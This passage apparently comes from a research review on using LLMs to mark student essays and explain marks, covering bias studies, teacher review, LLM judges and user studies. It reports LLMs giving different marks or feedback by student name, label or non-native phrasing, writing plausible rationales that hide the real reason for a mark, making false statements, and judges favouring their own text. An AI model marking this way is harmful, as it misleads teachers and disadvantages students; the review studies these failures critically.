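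Students who write plainly, or in a second language with a smaller vocabulary, could be disadvantaged. The report raises the possibility that some groups would be affected more than others, but it doesn't break down the marks by group. It also didn't count false statements in the AI feedback, which was three to eight times longer than the examiners' feedback.

### What a good average can hide

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (August 2026) covers a different study, by Kay and colleagues. The article mentions a 40-mark gap between an AI and a human grade for an essay, but in the paper that gap is for a single criterion, organisation. The largest gap for a whole essay was 24 marks, which is still enough to turn a comfortable pass into a fail.

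The study compared marks from the two versions of ChatGPT, each prompted in four ways, with the original human marks for 50 first-year essays. The human average was 66.1, and the AI averages ranged from 3.6 below it to 7.3 above it. The gaps were larger for individual essays. The AI's overall mark ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, and its mark for organisation ranged from 37 below to 40 above.

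Errors on different criteria can cancel out. If an LLM gives a student 20 marks too many for content and 20 too few for presentation, and the two count equally, her total is still right. But she will work on her presentation when she should be working on content. Criterion marks are part of the explanation, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate.

The compression was extreme in this study. An essay that a human gave 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one given 80 would get about 67. Some of this may be because the researchers deliberately included essays with unusually high and low marks, and only one person had marked each essay. Some of the top essays will have had a generous marker, so a second human would probably have given them less too. But that seems unlikely to explain why a 30-mark difference shrank to one.

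Yeadon and colleagues illustrate how averages can mislead with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but receive 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread are exactly right, but the best essay gets the worst mark. In a similar but less extreme result with 55 real physics essays, showing the LLMs examples of marked work brought their average mark close to the human average, but their agreement with human markers on the ranking of the essays stayed near zero. On structured questions, rank agreement was above 0.6. The human marks may themselves have been unreliable, so the essay result doesn't prove that the LLMs ranked the essays wrongly, but the matching averages are no evidence that they ranked them correctly.

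### Does the author's identity change the mark?

The simplest way to test for bias is to submit the same work under different names. Popov did this with four documents, changing the filename so that each seemed to come from Sergey, Chen or nobody in particular. Chen's average mark out of 10 was 0.05 lower than Sergey's with both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and barely lower with GPT-6.1 Sol.

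The effects on individual documents were larger than the averages and went in both directions. Gemini gave the economics answer 0.24 marks more when it was attributed to Chen, and an extract from a book 0.35 marks less. With 152 runs for each combination, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are hard to interpret as prejudice, though, because the experiment used only two human names and the direction depended on the document. Whatever the cause, a student called Chen who had written the book extract would tend to get a lower mark. The models returned only a number, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have justified the difference.

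*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test by the researcher Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, gave identical writing different scores depending on cues about the student's race, social class and schooling.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examined real essays instead. An LLM made larger scoring errors for non-native English writers when it correctly identified them as non-native, although the pattern varied between essay topics and reversed in one. Gender made little difference overall. Because different students wrote the essays, this is weaker evidence of bias than an experiment with identical work would be.

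The way the text was written had the largest effects on marks. Non-native phrasing lowered an essay's mark by 0.9 to 1.35 out of 10 in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, far more than the name Chen did on average in Popov's. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that removing names from scripts would do little for the students most at risk. None of these experiments measured how information about a student's disability affects an LLM's marks.

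### Same essay, different comments

The evidence about disability is better for the wording of feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four LLMs, including GPT-4o, comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then had the models comment on the same essays with one sentence added to the prompt, such as "The student has a learning disability designation."

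For each label, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback. For English learners, these included "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe", while words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" appeared less often. The table shows roughly what share of the feedback these 20 words made up, excluding common words and words from the essay topic.

| Label | Without the label | With the label |
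|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers chose words that were more common with the label and then measured them in the same feedback. The comments themselves are more convincing. GPT-4o told a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". It told students labelled Black that their personal stories were powerful, but more often advised students labelled White to avoid the first person and stick to evidence. If the mark scheme rewards evidence, the friendlier advice could lower the Black students' marks.

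Some tailoring is reasonable, since the prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and an English learner may want more help with verbs. But the essays contained the same mistakes with and without the label, and the extra comments on language took the place of comments on the argument. Students labeled as having a learning disability got more praise and simpler suggestions, which may be pleasant to read but gives them less to work on.

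When the LLMs were given only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A tool that passes a student's official designations to an LLM therefore seems riskier than one that passes only a name. Tan and colleagues didn't measure marks, so the same models might have given every version of an essay the same mark.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six LLMs on 600 essays attributed to John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. They converted the feedback into numerical representations of its meaning and measured the distances between them. The feedback differed slightly for GPT-5 mini, moderately for GPT-4o mini and strongly for Llama 3 8B. They detected no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models. Changing male words in the essays to female ones shifted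 the feedback from all six models, but changing female words to male ones made no clear difference.

These distances are hard to interpret. "Well done, Emily" and "Well done, John" would count as different even if the advice that followed was identical. As a baseline, the researchers ran some essays twice without changing anything. The two sets of comments were about as far apart as comments shuffled at random, but they would be expected to be closer if the measure captures what the LLM said about each essay.

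The researchers also read samples of the feedback and found more language that supports a student's autonomy ("you could explore") for boys and more controlling language ("you must") for girls. Tan and colleagues found something closer to the reverse, with "consider" and "may" more common for girls. Both studies found that gender can change the wording, but who gets the gentler advice may depend on the model and the prompt.

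### How a biased mark gets past a reader

A true comment can hide a penalty for style, as it did with Amira's spelling. If an LLM gives the formal version of an essay 8 out of 10 and the informal version 6, it could explain the 6 with the comment that the argument needs more development, which is true of nearly every student essay, including the version that got 8.

Biased comments are just as hard to spot one at a time. "Check the apostrophe in line 3" and "Add evidence for this claim" are both good advice. But if an English learner keeps getting the first kind of comment and a classmate with the same marks keeps getting the second, their essays may be quite different by the end of the school year. Their teacher would notice the pattern only by comparing the comments each student received over many assignments.

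### Are human markers any fairer?

Teachers have similar biases. The research that Tan and colleagues review found that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to over-praise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. It also links stereotypes about learning disabilities and English learners to lower expectations. The LLMs may have learned these biases from people. The study can't show whether the LLMs are more biased than teachers, because no teachers commented on the 600 essays under the same conditions.

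Some evidence favours AI. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report results from No More Marking, the company they help run, in *The black box of AI assessment*. Two people agree about 85% of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better, and the company's AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Christodoulou reviewed the big disagreements and found that most came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. An AI judge that ignored handwriting could narrow the gap for pupils who struggle to write neatly. However, the company sells the service, and the paper gives no results for different groups of pupils.

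A smaller gap between groups' average marks doesn't always mean that marking is fairer. At Cambridge, the spread of Gemini's marks in the OpRaise study was 47% of the spread of the examiners' marks. If examiners gave one group of students an average of 68 and another 60, and an LLM compressed all the marks to that extent, the gap would fall from 8 marks to just under 4. It would shrink only because the LLM was bad at telling strong essays from weak ones, and the best students in the lower-scoring group would lose marks they had earned.

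## What does expert pedagogical review find, and can another AI do it?

A teacher who reads an LLM's explanation alongside the student's work can catch many faults that the student would miss. A history teacher with Amira's essay and the mark scheme can check whether a comment is true, civil and consistent with the mark scheme, and judge whether its advice is sound and feasible. For example, advice to read two academic histories of the Weimar Republic might suit an undergraduate, but not a sixteen-year-old with eight other exams.

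Some comments are true and friendly but don't help the student. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, describe a programming student who had to say what a piece of code does. A good answer was that it prints two numbers in order, but the student described the code line by line. One comment said the answer was very close and questioned only the word "input". Reviewers gave the comment full marks for tone and none for identifying the problem or for guidance.

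Reviewers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Amira's teacher discovered the effect of spelling only by running the essay again. Reviewers who read one comment at a time also miss patterns across groups, such as the extra advice about apostrophes given to English learners.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. If 1% of explanations contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 40 of them has a 67% chance of seeing none. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 100 explanations, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 1,500 faulty explanations in an exam with 50,000 candidates.

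### What teachers find when they look

Teachers' verdicts on AI feedback vary a lot, partly because researchers ask them different things. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated an LLM's comments on student code 60 times, calling them correct 55 times and partly correct 5 times. They agreed much less about whether the comments were good teaching. For example, they disagreed about whether a hint should reveal a missing calculation.

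The results appear far worse in a survey from *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), where only 57% of teachers said the AI feedback was clear and actionable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. But these are percentages of teachers, not comments. A teacher who saw one misleading comment among fifty good ones could have called the feedback either clear or misleading, so the 18% is weak evidence of how often the comments were wrong.

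Ranking explanations against each other can hide their errors. Chen and colleagues describe an older study by Balse and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and five teaching assistants explained the mistakes in 30 student programs. When teaching assistants ranked the explanations without knowing who wrote them, GPT-3.5's average rank was almost the same as the best assistant's. Two experienced instructors then checked GPT-3.5's explanations and found at least one incorrect statement in half of them.

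Reviewers can also miss what feedback leaves out. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that LLMs tend to prioritize grammar where experts address ideas and argument, especially without an explicit rubric. A teacher could approve five correct comments on an essay's grammar without noticing that none mentions its weak argument.

The LLM did well in the more careful comparison by Chen and colleagues. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on answers from a programming course, and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote 90. Three researchers scored all the comments out of 10 without knowing whether an assistant or the LLM had written them. The LLM averaged 8.5. The assistants ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two scored higher than the LLM.

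However, those scores are for hints on practice questions, and one of the five criteria was whether a comment avoided giving away the answer. A student who disputes an exam mark needs to know what the right answer was, so a hint that scored well could still be a poor explanation of a mark.

Teachers may approve AI feedback without reviewing it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback that 117 teachers could edit before sending. The teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any. Some of the unchanged drafts were probably fine, but nobody can tell from the logs whether a teacher read a draft before sending it, so a vendor can't use a high acceptance rate as evidence of quality. When teachers did edit, they often cut explanations down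 to short corrections, which may not have improved the feedback.

### Do experts see errors that other people miss?

In 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested LLM-generated explanations of loan decisions and diabetes predictions in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. Nine AI experts and eleven lay people compared an LLM's answers to users' questions with answers from fixed templates, rating each from 1 to 5.

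| Raters | Quality | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Factual accuracy | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay people | Factual accuracy | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Experts | Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 |
| Lay people | Plausibility | 3.29 | 4.26 |

The experts rated the LLM's answers as less accurate than the templates. The lay people rated them as slightly more accurate, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups gave the LLM's accuracy almost the same score, even though Feustel and colleagues warn that lay users over-rely on fluent text. The groups differed mainly over the templates, which the experts rated as very accurate and the lay people did not. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, so the lay raters may have marked down true statements for being badly written.

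The experts were better than lay people at spotting errors in one kind of answer, explanations of SHAP values, where the LLM sometimes misread which direction a bar in the chart pointed. Experts rated these answers 2.35 for accuracy, while lay people rated them 3.29. The experts also rated the LLM's answers in general as more plausible but less accurate than the templates, so they could at least distinguish plausibility from accuracy.

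Even so, individual experts hardly agreed about accuracy. The three who agreed most scored only 0.02 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a single expert's verdict on a single explanation would be worth very little. The experts also specialized in AI, so a geography teacher might have more trouble reading SHAP charts but be much more likely to notice that a comment misdescribes a river.

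### Educators who trusted a false explanation

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, gave educators a harder task. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed 21 university teachers of science and technology subjects. Each educator imagined teaching a course in which a neural network predicted who would pass. They first chose the kinds of student behaviour they expected to matter most. Then they saw three charts of what had influenced the model's predictions and picked the one they agreed with most.

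One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The third was a decoy that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate by turning signs of passing into signs of failing. The educators didn't know this. Each did the exercise for two courses, and they picked the decoy in 12 of the 42 choices. If they had picked at random, they would have chosen it about 14 times.

Educators tended to agree on a method within each course. For one course, nine of eleven chose LIME, and for another, eight of ten chose SHAP. But only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses. The researchers suggest that educators trusted whichever chart fitted what they already believed. That's plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the behaviours the educators had picked beforehand matched their chosen chart in only about 26% of cases.

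The educators couldn't run the model or change its inputs, and teaching experience doesn't reveal what a neural network did with a student's clicks. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that they were bad at their jobs, and asking more educators wouldn't have settled which chart was right.

The interviews ended with a summary of how the important behaviours differed between the two courses. From this summary, 18 of the 21 educators came up with at least one idea for improving a course, such as shorter videos or spreading the problems out more evenly. But shorter videos are a reasonable suggestion for almost any online course, and an explanation can prompt useful ideas even if it is wrong about the model.

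### What the iLLuMinaTE reviewers checked

Swamy and colleagues had far more text to review for iLLuMinaTE, the system that turns predictions about online students into advice. Three annotators had an hour of training, then all answered yes-or-no questions about the same 42 reports. (The paper's appendix gives the number as 48, which fits the design of two students, three explainers and eight prompts.) Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then divided up the rest, bringing the total annotated by humans to 315 reports.

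GPT-4o then answered the same questions about the 42 shared reports, which covered only two students, and agreed with the human answers 94.68% of the time. The researchers considered this high enough to have GPT-4o annotate all 21,915 explanations.

Most of the questions tested whether the LLM had followed its instructions. For the prompt that favours unusual, recent and controllable causes, the annotators had to say whether the causes in the report had been selected for those three qualities. A report could pass on all three and still recommend something no teacher would. None of the questions covered whether the advice suited the student or whether a teacher of the course would endorse it.

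People annotated only the long reports, which students never see. Only GPT-4o checked the short advice for students, with questions such as whether it suggested concrete actions, whether it sounded like a teacher, and whether the student could read it within five minutes. Nearly any output would pass the reading-time check, because the prompt limited the advice to 200 words, which take about a minute to read.

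Llama's advice scored at least 99.7% on this checklist with every explainer. Llama had praised a student's high engagement in a week when GPT-4o and Gemma called it low. The checklist had no question that would distinguish "you have been very active" from "you have hardly been active", since both describe a student's performance in a teacherly tone.

### Why 95% agreement can be unimpressive

Two raters who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

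$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose a human and an AI each say "yes" 95% of the time, independently of each other. They both say "yes" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both say "no" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so they agree on 90.5% of answers by chance. If their actual agreement is 94.68%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.9468 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only about 0.44.

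It also matters which answers they disagree on. In this example, the human says "no" to 50 of 1,000 answers. Agreement of 94.68% leaves about 53 disagreements, and about half of those are answers that the human rejected and the AI marked "yes", so the AI would catch only 23 of the 50 problems. A program that marked every answer "yes" would catch none of them, but its agreement with the human would be 95%, slightly higher than the AI's.

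The 0.44 is only an illustration, because Swamy and colleagues reported GPT-4o's agreement with people only as a percentage, and the true kappa also depends on how often each said "yes". Across all the explanations, the average share of "yes" answers was closer to 92%, which would put kappa at roughly 0.65 under the same assumptions. If half the answers had been "no", the same 94.68% agreement would give an excellent kappa of 0.89.

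Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if almost every answer is the same. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two of the human reviewers agreed on the conversational tone score for 94% of comments, but their kappa was only 0.24. Nearly every comment had a good tone, so a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low. The most useful figure for a school is the share of explanations rejected by teachers that the AI also rejected.

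### How good are AI judges?

*SocraticRepair* (2026) reports encouraging agreement between an LLM judge and a person who both scored 40 replies from a programming tutor, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.83. But the person was a third-year undergraduate, so the judge might only have matched a student's idea of good teaching.

How well an AI judge appears to agree with experts depends on which experts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If experts disagree often enough, an AI can match at least one of them on most questions and still disagree with the majority on many.

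LLM judges also favour text that LLMs wrote. Chen and colleagues had o1 score the same 360 comments as the human reviewers, using the same rubric. It scored its own comments higher than the reviewers did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower. It also rated two assistants about equally, although the reviewers had given one an average of 9.6 and the other 7.0. Reviewers agreed with each other more on whether a comment identified the student's mistake (kappa 0.44 to 0.46 between pairs) than they did with o1 (0.14 to 0.28).

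The comparison was a little unfair to o1 because the human reviewers had three practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements, while o1 had only the rubric. A newer model with good examples would probably do better, but a school would need to test it against its own teachers.

Using a different company's model as the judge may not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and different LLMs often find the same text predictable. A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges' scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to a human panel's. It also cites a more hopeful result, in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge.

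An AI reviewer is still useful because it can read every explanation. *Dean of LLM Tutors* cites evidence that checking AI feedback before students receive it can reduce invented content. If the AI rejects an explanation, a teacher can check it with little effort. The explanations it passes are the bigger risk, so teachers should also read a random sample of those to find out what the AI misses.

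### A sound review

The reviewers should teach the subject to students of the right age, so Amira's rationale should go to people who teach history to sixteen-year-olds. Advice to Ben needs a reviewer who knows what support his college offers and whether he could realistically use it.

Before reading an explanation, each reviewer should read the work and write down its main strengths and weaknesses, so that it's easier to notice if the explanation omits something important. Reviewers should see explanations by both teachers and the AI, without knowing who wrote each one. It would also help to include a few that are accurate but clumsily written, since a reviewer who rejects those may be judging the prose rather than the content.

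Two reviewers should work independently on the same explanations. If the second reads only what the first has flagged, as Herklotz and colleagues did with the statistics exam, nobody finds the errors the first missed.

If two reviewers work independently, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, including 5 of the same ones. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's errors, so their 8 are probably about half of the total, which would be 16. Together they found 13, so about 3 remain. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

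Planted errors give another estimate. Exam boards in England already use a similar method to check marking. Senior examiners agree the marks for some answers in advance, and the boards mix these "seeds" into the live marking at random, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that examiners whose marks for the seeds differ too much from the agreed marks may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

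To estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, a school could add 20 faulty explanations to a pile of 200 real ones. One might praise unemployment figures that aren't in the essay, another might apply a criterion from the wrong mark scheme, and a third might give advice suited to a much older student. If the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 and also finds 9 errors in the real explanations, the real ones probably contain about 12 errors. They could contain more if the planted errors were easier to spot. The school can test an AI reviewer on the same pile.

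The school should keep every reviewer's verdict, including those the other reviewers disagreed with. Chen and colleagues used the middle of three scores for each criterion, so a comment with scores of 2, 2 and 0 counted as a 2, even though they considered a comment unacceptable if it deserved a 0 on any criterion. Pairs of reviewers gave opposite extremes, 0 and 2, in 14% to 21% of cases when scoring whether a comment recognised what the student had got right. The reviewer who gave the 0 may have misread the comment, or may have been the only one to notice that it praised something the student never wrote.

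## What have user studies with students and teachers shown?

Expert reviewers can judge whether an explanation is accurate and sensible, but not how it will affect its readers. A sensible rationale might still persuade a busy teacher to accept a wrong mark. Researchers study such effects by showing explanations to students and teachers and recording what they say and do. People in these studies tend to like LLM explanations and feel more confident after reading them, but there is much less evidence that the explanations help anyone catch a mistake.

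### Why researchers start where nothing is at stake

To learn whether teachers notice wrong marks, researchers have to show them some. They can't easily do that with real exam results without putting students at risk, so they usually begin with low-risk user studies, in which no real grade or opportunity depends on the outcome. These studies are also easier to interpret, because researchers can show the same answer to a thousand teachers, change one detail for half of them and compare the results. They can also choose an answer whose right mark is known, whereas in live marking people often disagree about the right mark.

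However, teachers filling in an online survey have no marking deadline and don't have to explain their decisions to parents. Participants may be careless because nothing depends on their answers, or unusually careful because they know researchers will read them. The results could therefore understate or overstate how careful they are in practice.

It also matters what a study measures. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do a task with explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. Some studies simply ask which explanation people like best. For consequential decisions, the possible measures run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

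1. Preference: Ben likes one explanation of his at-risk flag better than another.
2. Felt trust: Ben says that he trusts the explanation, or that he understands it.
3. Understanding: Ben can correctly say what would have changed the prediction.
4. Calibrated reliance: Ben's tutor accepts the flag if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong.
5. Educational outcome: Ben gets the help he needs and learns more than he would have without it.

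An explanation with an invented reason could easily score well on preference and felt trust, but it would probably score badly on understanding, because Ben would make wrong predictions from it. Most of the positive findings about LLM explanations concern preference and felt trust.

### What 114 students preferred

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanations from iLLuMinaTE, their system for turning predictions into advice, on 114 students. They recruited the students through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and paid them an average of £9 an hour. As a role-play, they told participants that the explanations concerned their own performance in three online courses. The explanations were actually based on the records of six other people who had taken the courses.

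For each course, participants saw two sets of four explanations and picked a favourite from each set. Each explanation had a short text and a graph. In each set, three explanations came from iLLuMinaTE and one was a baseline that presented the results of LIME, CEM or MC-LIME in a fixed template. The paper's main result is that students preferred iLLuMinaTE explanations "89.52% of the time".

The paper doesn't give a formula for this figure, but it seems to be the share of choices that went to any of the three LLM versions. If so, participants who picked at random would have "preferred" iLLuMinaTE 75% of the time. Comparing single explanations is more informative. The baseline would have won about 10.5% of the choices and each LLM version about 29.8% on average, nearly three times as many. That is still a clear preference, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

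It is less clear whether the students were choosing LLM writing or a more personal text with more specific advice, which most people would prefer whoever wrote it. One baseline text began "This student is predicted to pass the course with likelihood 74.54%" and listed measures with names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions" and "CompetencyAlignment". Its only advice was that improving on these behaviours could help. The LLM versions addressed the reader as "you" and suggested what to study in each of the following weeks, such as modulation and interpolation in week 6.

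A fairer baseline would have been a template in ordinary English, such as "You passed no problems in weeks 4 and 5. Try the set on interpolation next week." If students liked the template just as much, the school could use it instead of an LLM, which might make things up.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For usefulness, for example, one LLM version averaged 4.18, compared with 3.59 for the baseline. Ratings did not differ significantly between the LLM versions, although they followed quite different theories of what makes a good explanation. The choice of explainer also made no overall difference to which theories students preferred.

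CEM and LIME gave different reasons for what seems to be the same student's prediction. Participants had no way to tell which reasons better described the model, so they could like both. Swamy and colleagues withheld the six students' actual results to avoid biasing the ratings. That makes sense in a study of preferences, but it means a high trustworthiness rating can't show that an explanation deserved trust.

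The instructions also described the prediction model as very good and "over 90% accurate". Its balanced accuracy was 90.8% for one course, but much lower for the other two. Ordinary accuracy can be higher than balanced accuracy when most students fail, so the claim may be technically true. It could still have led people to trust the model more than they would have if they had seen its mistakes.

### The simulated improvement in performance

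The paper also reports that participants who preferred iLLuMinaTE explanations improved their performance by 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. These gains were simulated, not measured in students. Participants read an explanation and picked one of ten actions for the following week. The researchers then raised the measures that matched the action by 25 percentiles in the example student's record and had a model predict the result again.

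As with the advice to log in more, a more favorable prediction doesn't show that the change would cause a student to pass. The simulation also assumes that students who intend to study more regularly will do so, but they may not.

Even as a simulation, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Nearly all of the ten actions involved working more, earlier or more regularly, so actions picked at random would probably have raised the predictions too. The most popular choices were to study more regularly (200 responses) and to attempt more problems (147), while only 10 responses were to solve quizzes faster. Students might well have made the two popular choices without reading the explanations.

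Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that six base students are too few to generalise from. They also cite a 2022 study by Hur and colleagues in which interventions based on explainers produced limited learning gains compared with expert feedback. Only a randomised trial on a real course would show whether iLLuMinaTE does better.

### Feeling informed

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants interpreted charts from explainers with and without an LLM's explanation. They rated their understanding of the charts and their trust in them higher with the explanation. The results were similar among the 75 participants whose attention the researchers had verified.

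Both ratings are self-reports. If an explanation helped people see that a model was unreliable, their understanding should go up and their trust should go down. When both go up, the models may be good, or people may just feel better about something once it has been explained to them. Similarly, in a study of 41 chemistry teachers, those who understood an explanation better also tended to trust the tool more and be more willing to use it. The teachers also understood explanations in terms of the subject more easily than explanations in terms of data.

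People can badly overestimate how well they understand something. In Hong and Roth's experiment, participants' confidence rose far more than their accuracy. Other kinds of explanation can mislead people too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes research in which explanations based on rules and examples often made users rely more on an AI's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. It also cites a survey that found user studies often give inconsistent results, so the effect of one kind of explanation may not hold for another.

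### Do teachers correct a wrong mark?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured what teachers did instead of how they felt. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answers to an exercise in their subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

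The 5 was too low in the harsh case, where four of the student's five answers were right and the fair mark was 8. It was too high in the generous case, where only one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they only had to count. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. The table shows the average errors and the difference the AI label made, adjusted for characteristics such as teachers' age, education and subject.

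| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average error, human label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh case, the error was 22% larger with the AI label, based on the adjusted difference of 0.30. The unadjusted difference between the averages was 0.20, or about 14%. If no teacher gave more than 8, the average mark was about 6.6 with the human label and 6.4 with the AI label. This is a small effect on one exercise, but it could matter to a student near a pass mark, or to a country that marked everything this way.

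In the generous case, Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels. The label may still have had an effect, because the interval is wide enough to include one as large as in the harsh case. They do report that the two cases differed significantly in a combined analysis.

The errors were large whatever the label. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been wrong by 3 marks, and the average teacher corrected only about half of that error in the harsh case and even less in the generous one. The obvious explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, but no group of teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so it's hard to say how much of the error was due to it. Some teachers may have given marks for effort, or thought the answers didn't all deserve equal weight.

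Monash University announced the results under the headline *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, but the results don't support such a broad claim. The teachers rated the supposed AI marker less favourably than the human one, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet on average they corrected harsh marks attributed to AI less than those attributed to a colleague. A school therefore can't assume that staff who say they are sceptical of AI marking will catch its errors.

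The reason for the effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers regarding the AI as more competent than a human colleague. But teachers in the same study rated the AI's ability lower than the human's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying those marks.

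The label made the biggest difference among humanities teachers (0.53 marks) and had no clear effect among mathematics and science teachers. It also made a clear difference among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Some of the intervals for these groups overlap, so the comparisons are tentative. If the result for humanities teachers holds up, it is worrying for essay marking, which can't be done by counting right and wrong answers.

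### The missing rationale

Teachers in the Greek experiment saw only a mark. An AI marking tool would normally give reasons as well, which could either expose a wrong mark or make it more convincing. If the reason given was "only two or three answers are correct" and the teacher could see four, the mistake would be obvious. But "the answers show partial understanding" would make the same mark of 5 seem carefully judged.

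The same three researchers have registered a trial that could help settle this, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare three conditions: no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, and a suggested grade with a one-sentence rationale and context about the task or rubric. Some suggestions would be wrong, so the researchers could test whether teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry lists no results and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

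The design would fill the most obvious gap in the Greek experiment by including teachers who see no suggestion. But one group gets the rationale and the context together, so if those teachers do better, it could be because the rubric reminded them what to look for. LLMs can also write convincing rationales for wrong marks, so a trial that used vague or obviously bad ones would make teachers look more vigilant than they are.

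In another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to test whether AI support changes how much a student's name affects teachers' marks. They will compare guidance from an AI that researchers have trained for this purpose with ordinary AI access and with no AI.

### Better comments, similar marks

Li, Shan and colleagues tested rationales on educators in *When AI explains in natural language* (2025). According to a summary in Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, educators who saw explanations in ordinary language wrote significantly better feedback than those who had no AI support or saw only highlights of important words. They were also much more satisfied and more willing to use the tool, but their marks were not significantly more accurate.

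A rationale gives educators ready-made points about the student's work, so some of the improvement in their comments may come from repeating what the LLM wrote. But the summary also reports that educators who had used the AI's explanations assessed work more effectively in later tasks, even without the AI. If that finding is correct, they learned something from the explanations, although according to the summary, researchers still need to confirm any long-term effect.

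If the mark is wrong, a better-written comment doesn't help the student much, and may make her less likely to question it.

### Reasons make people agree

The best evidence on calibrated reliance in education comes from *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of tutoring. Its 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited through Prolific. They judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

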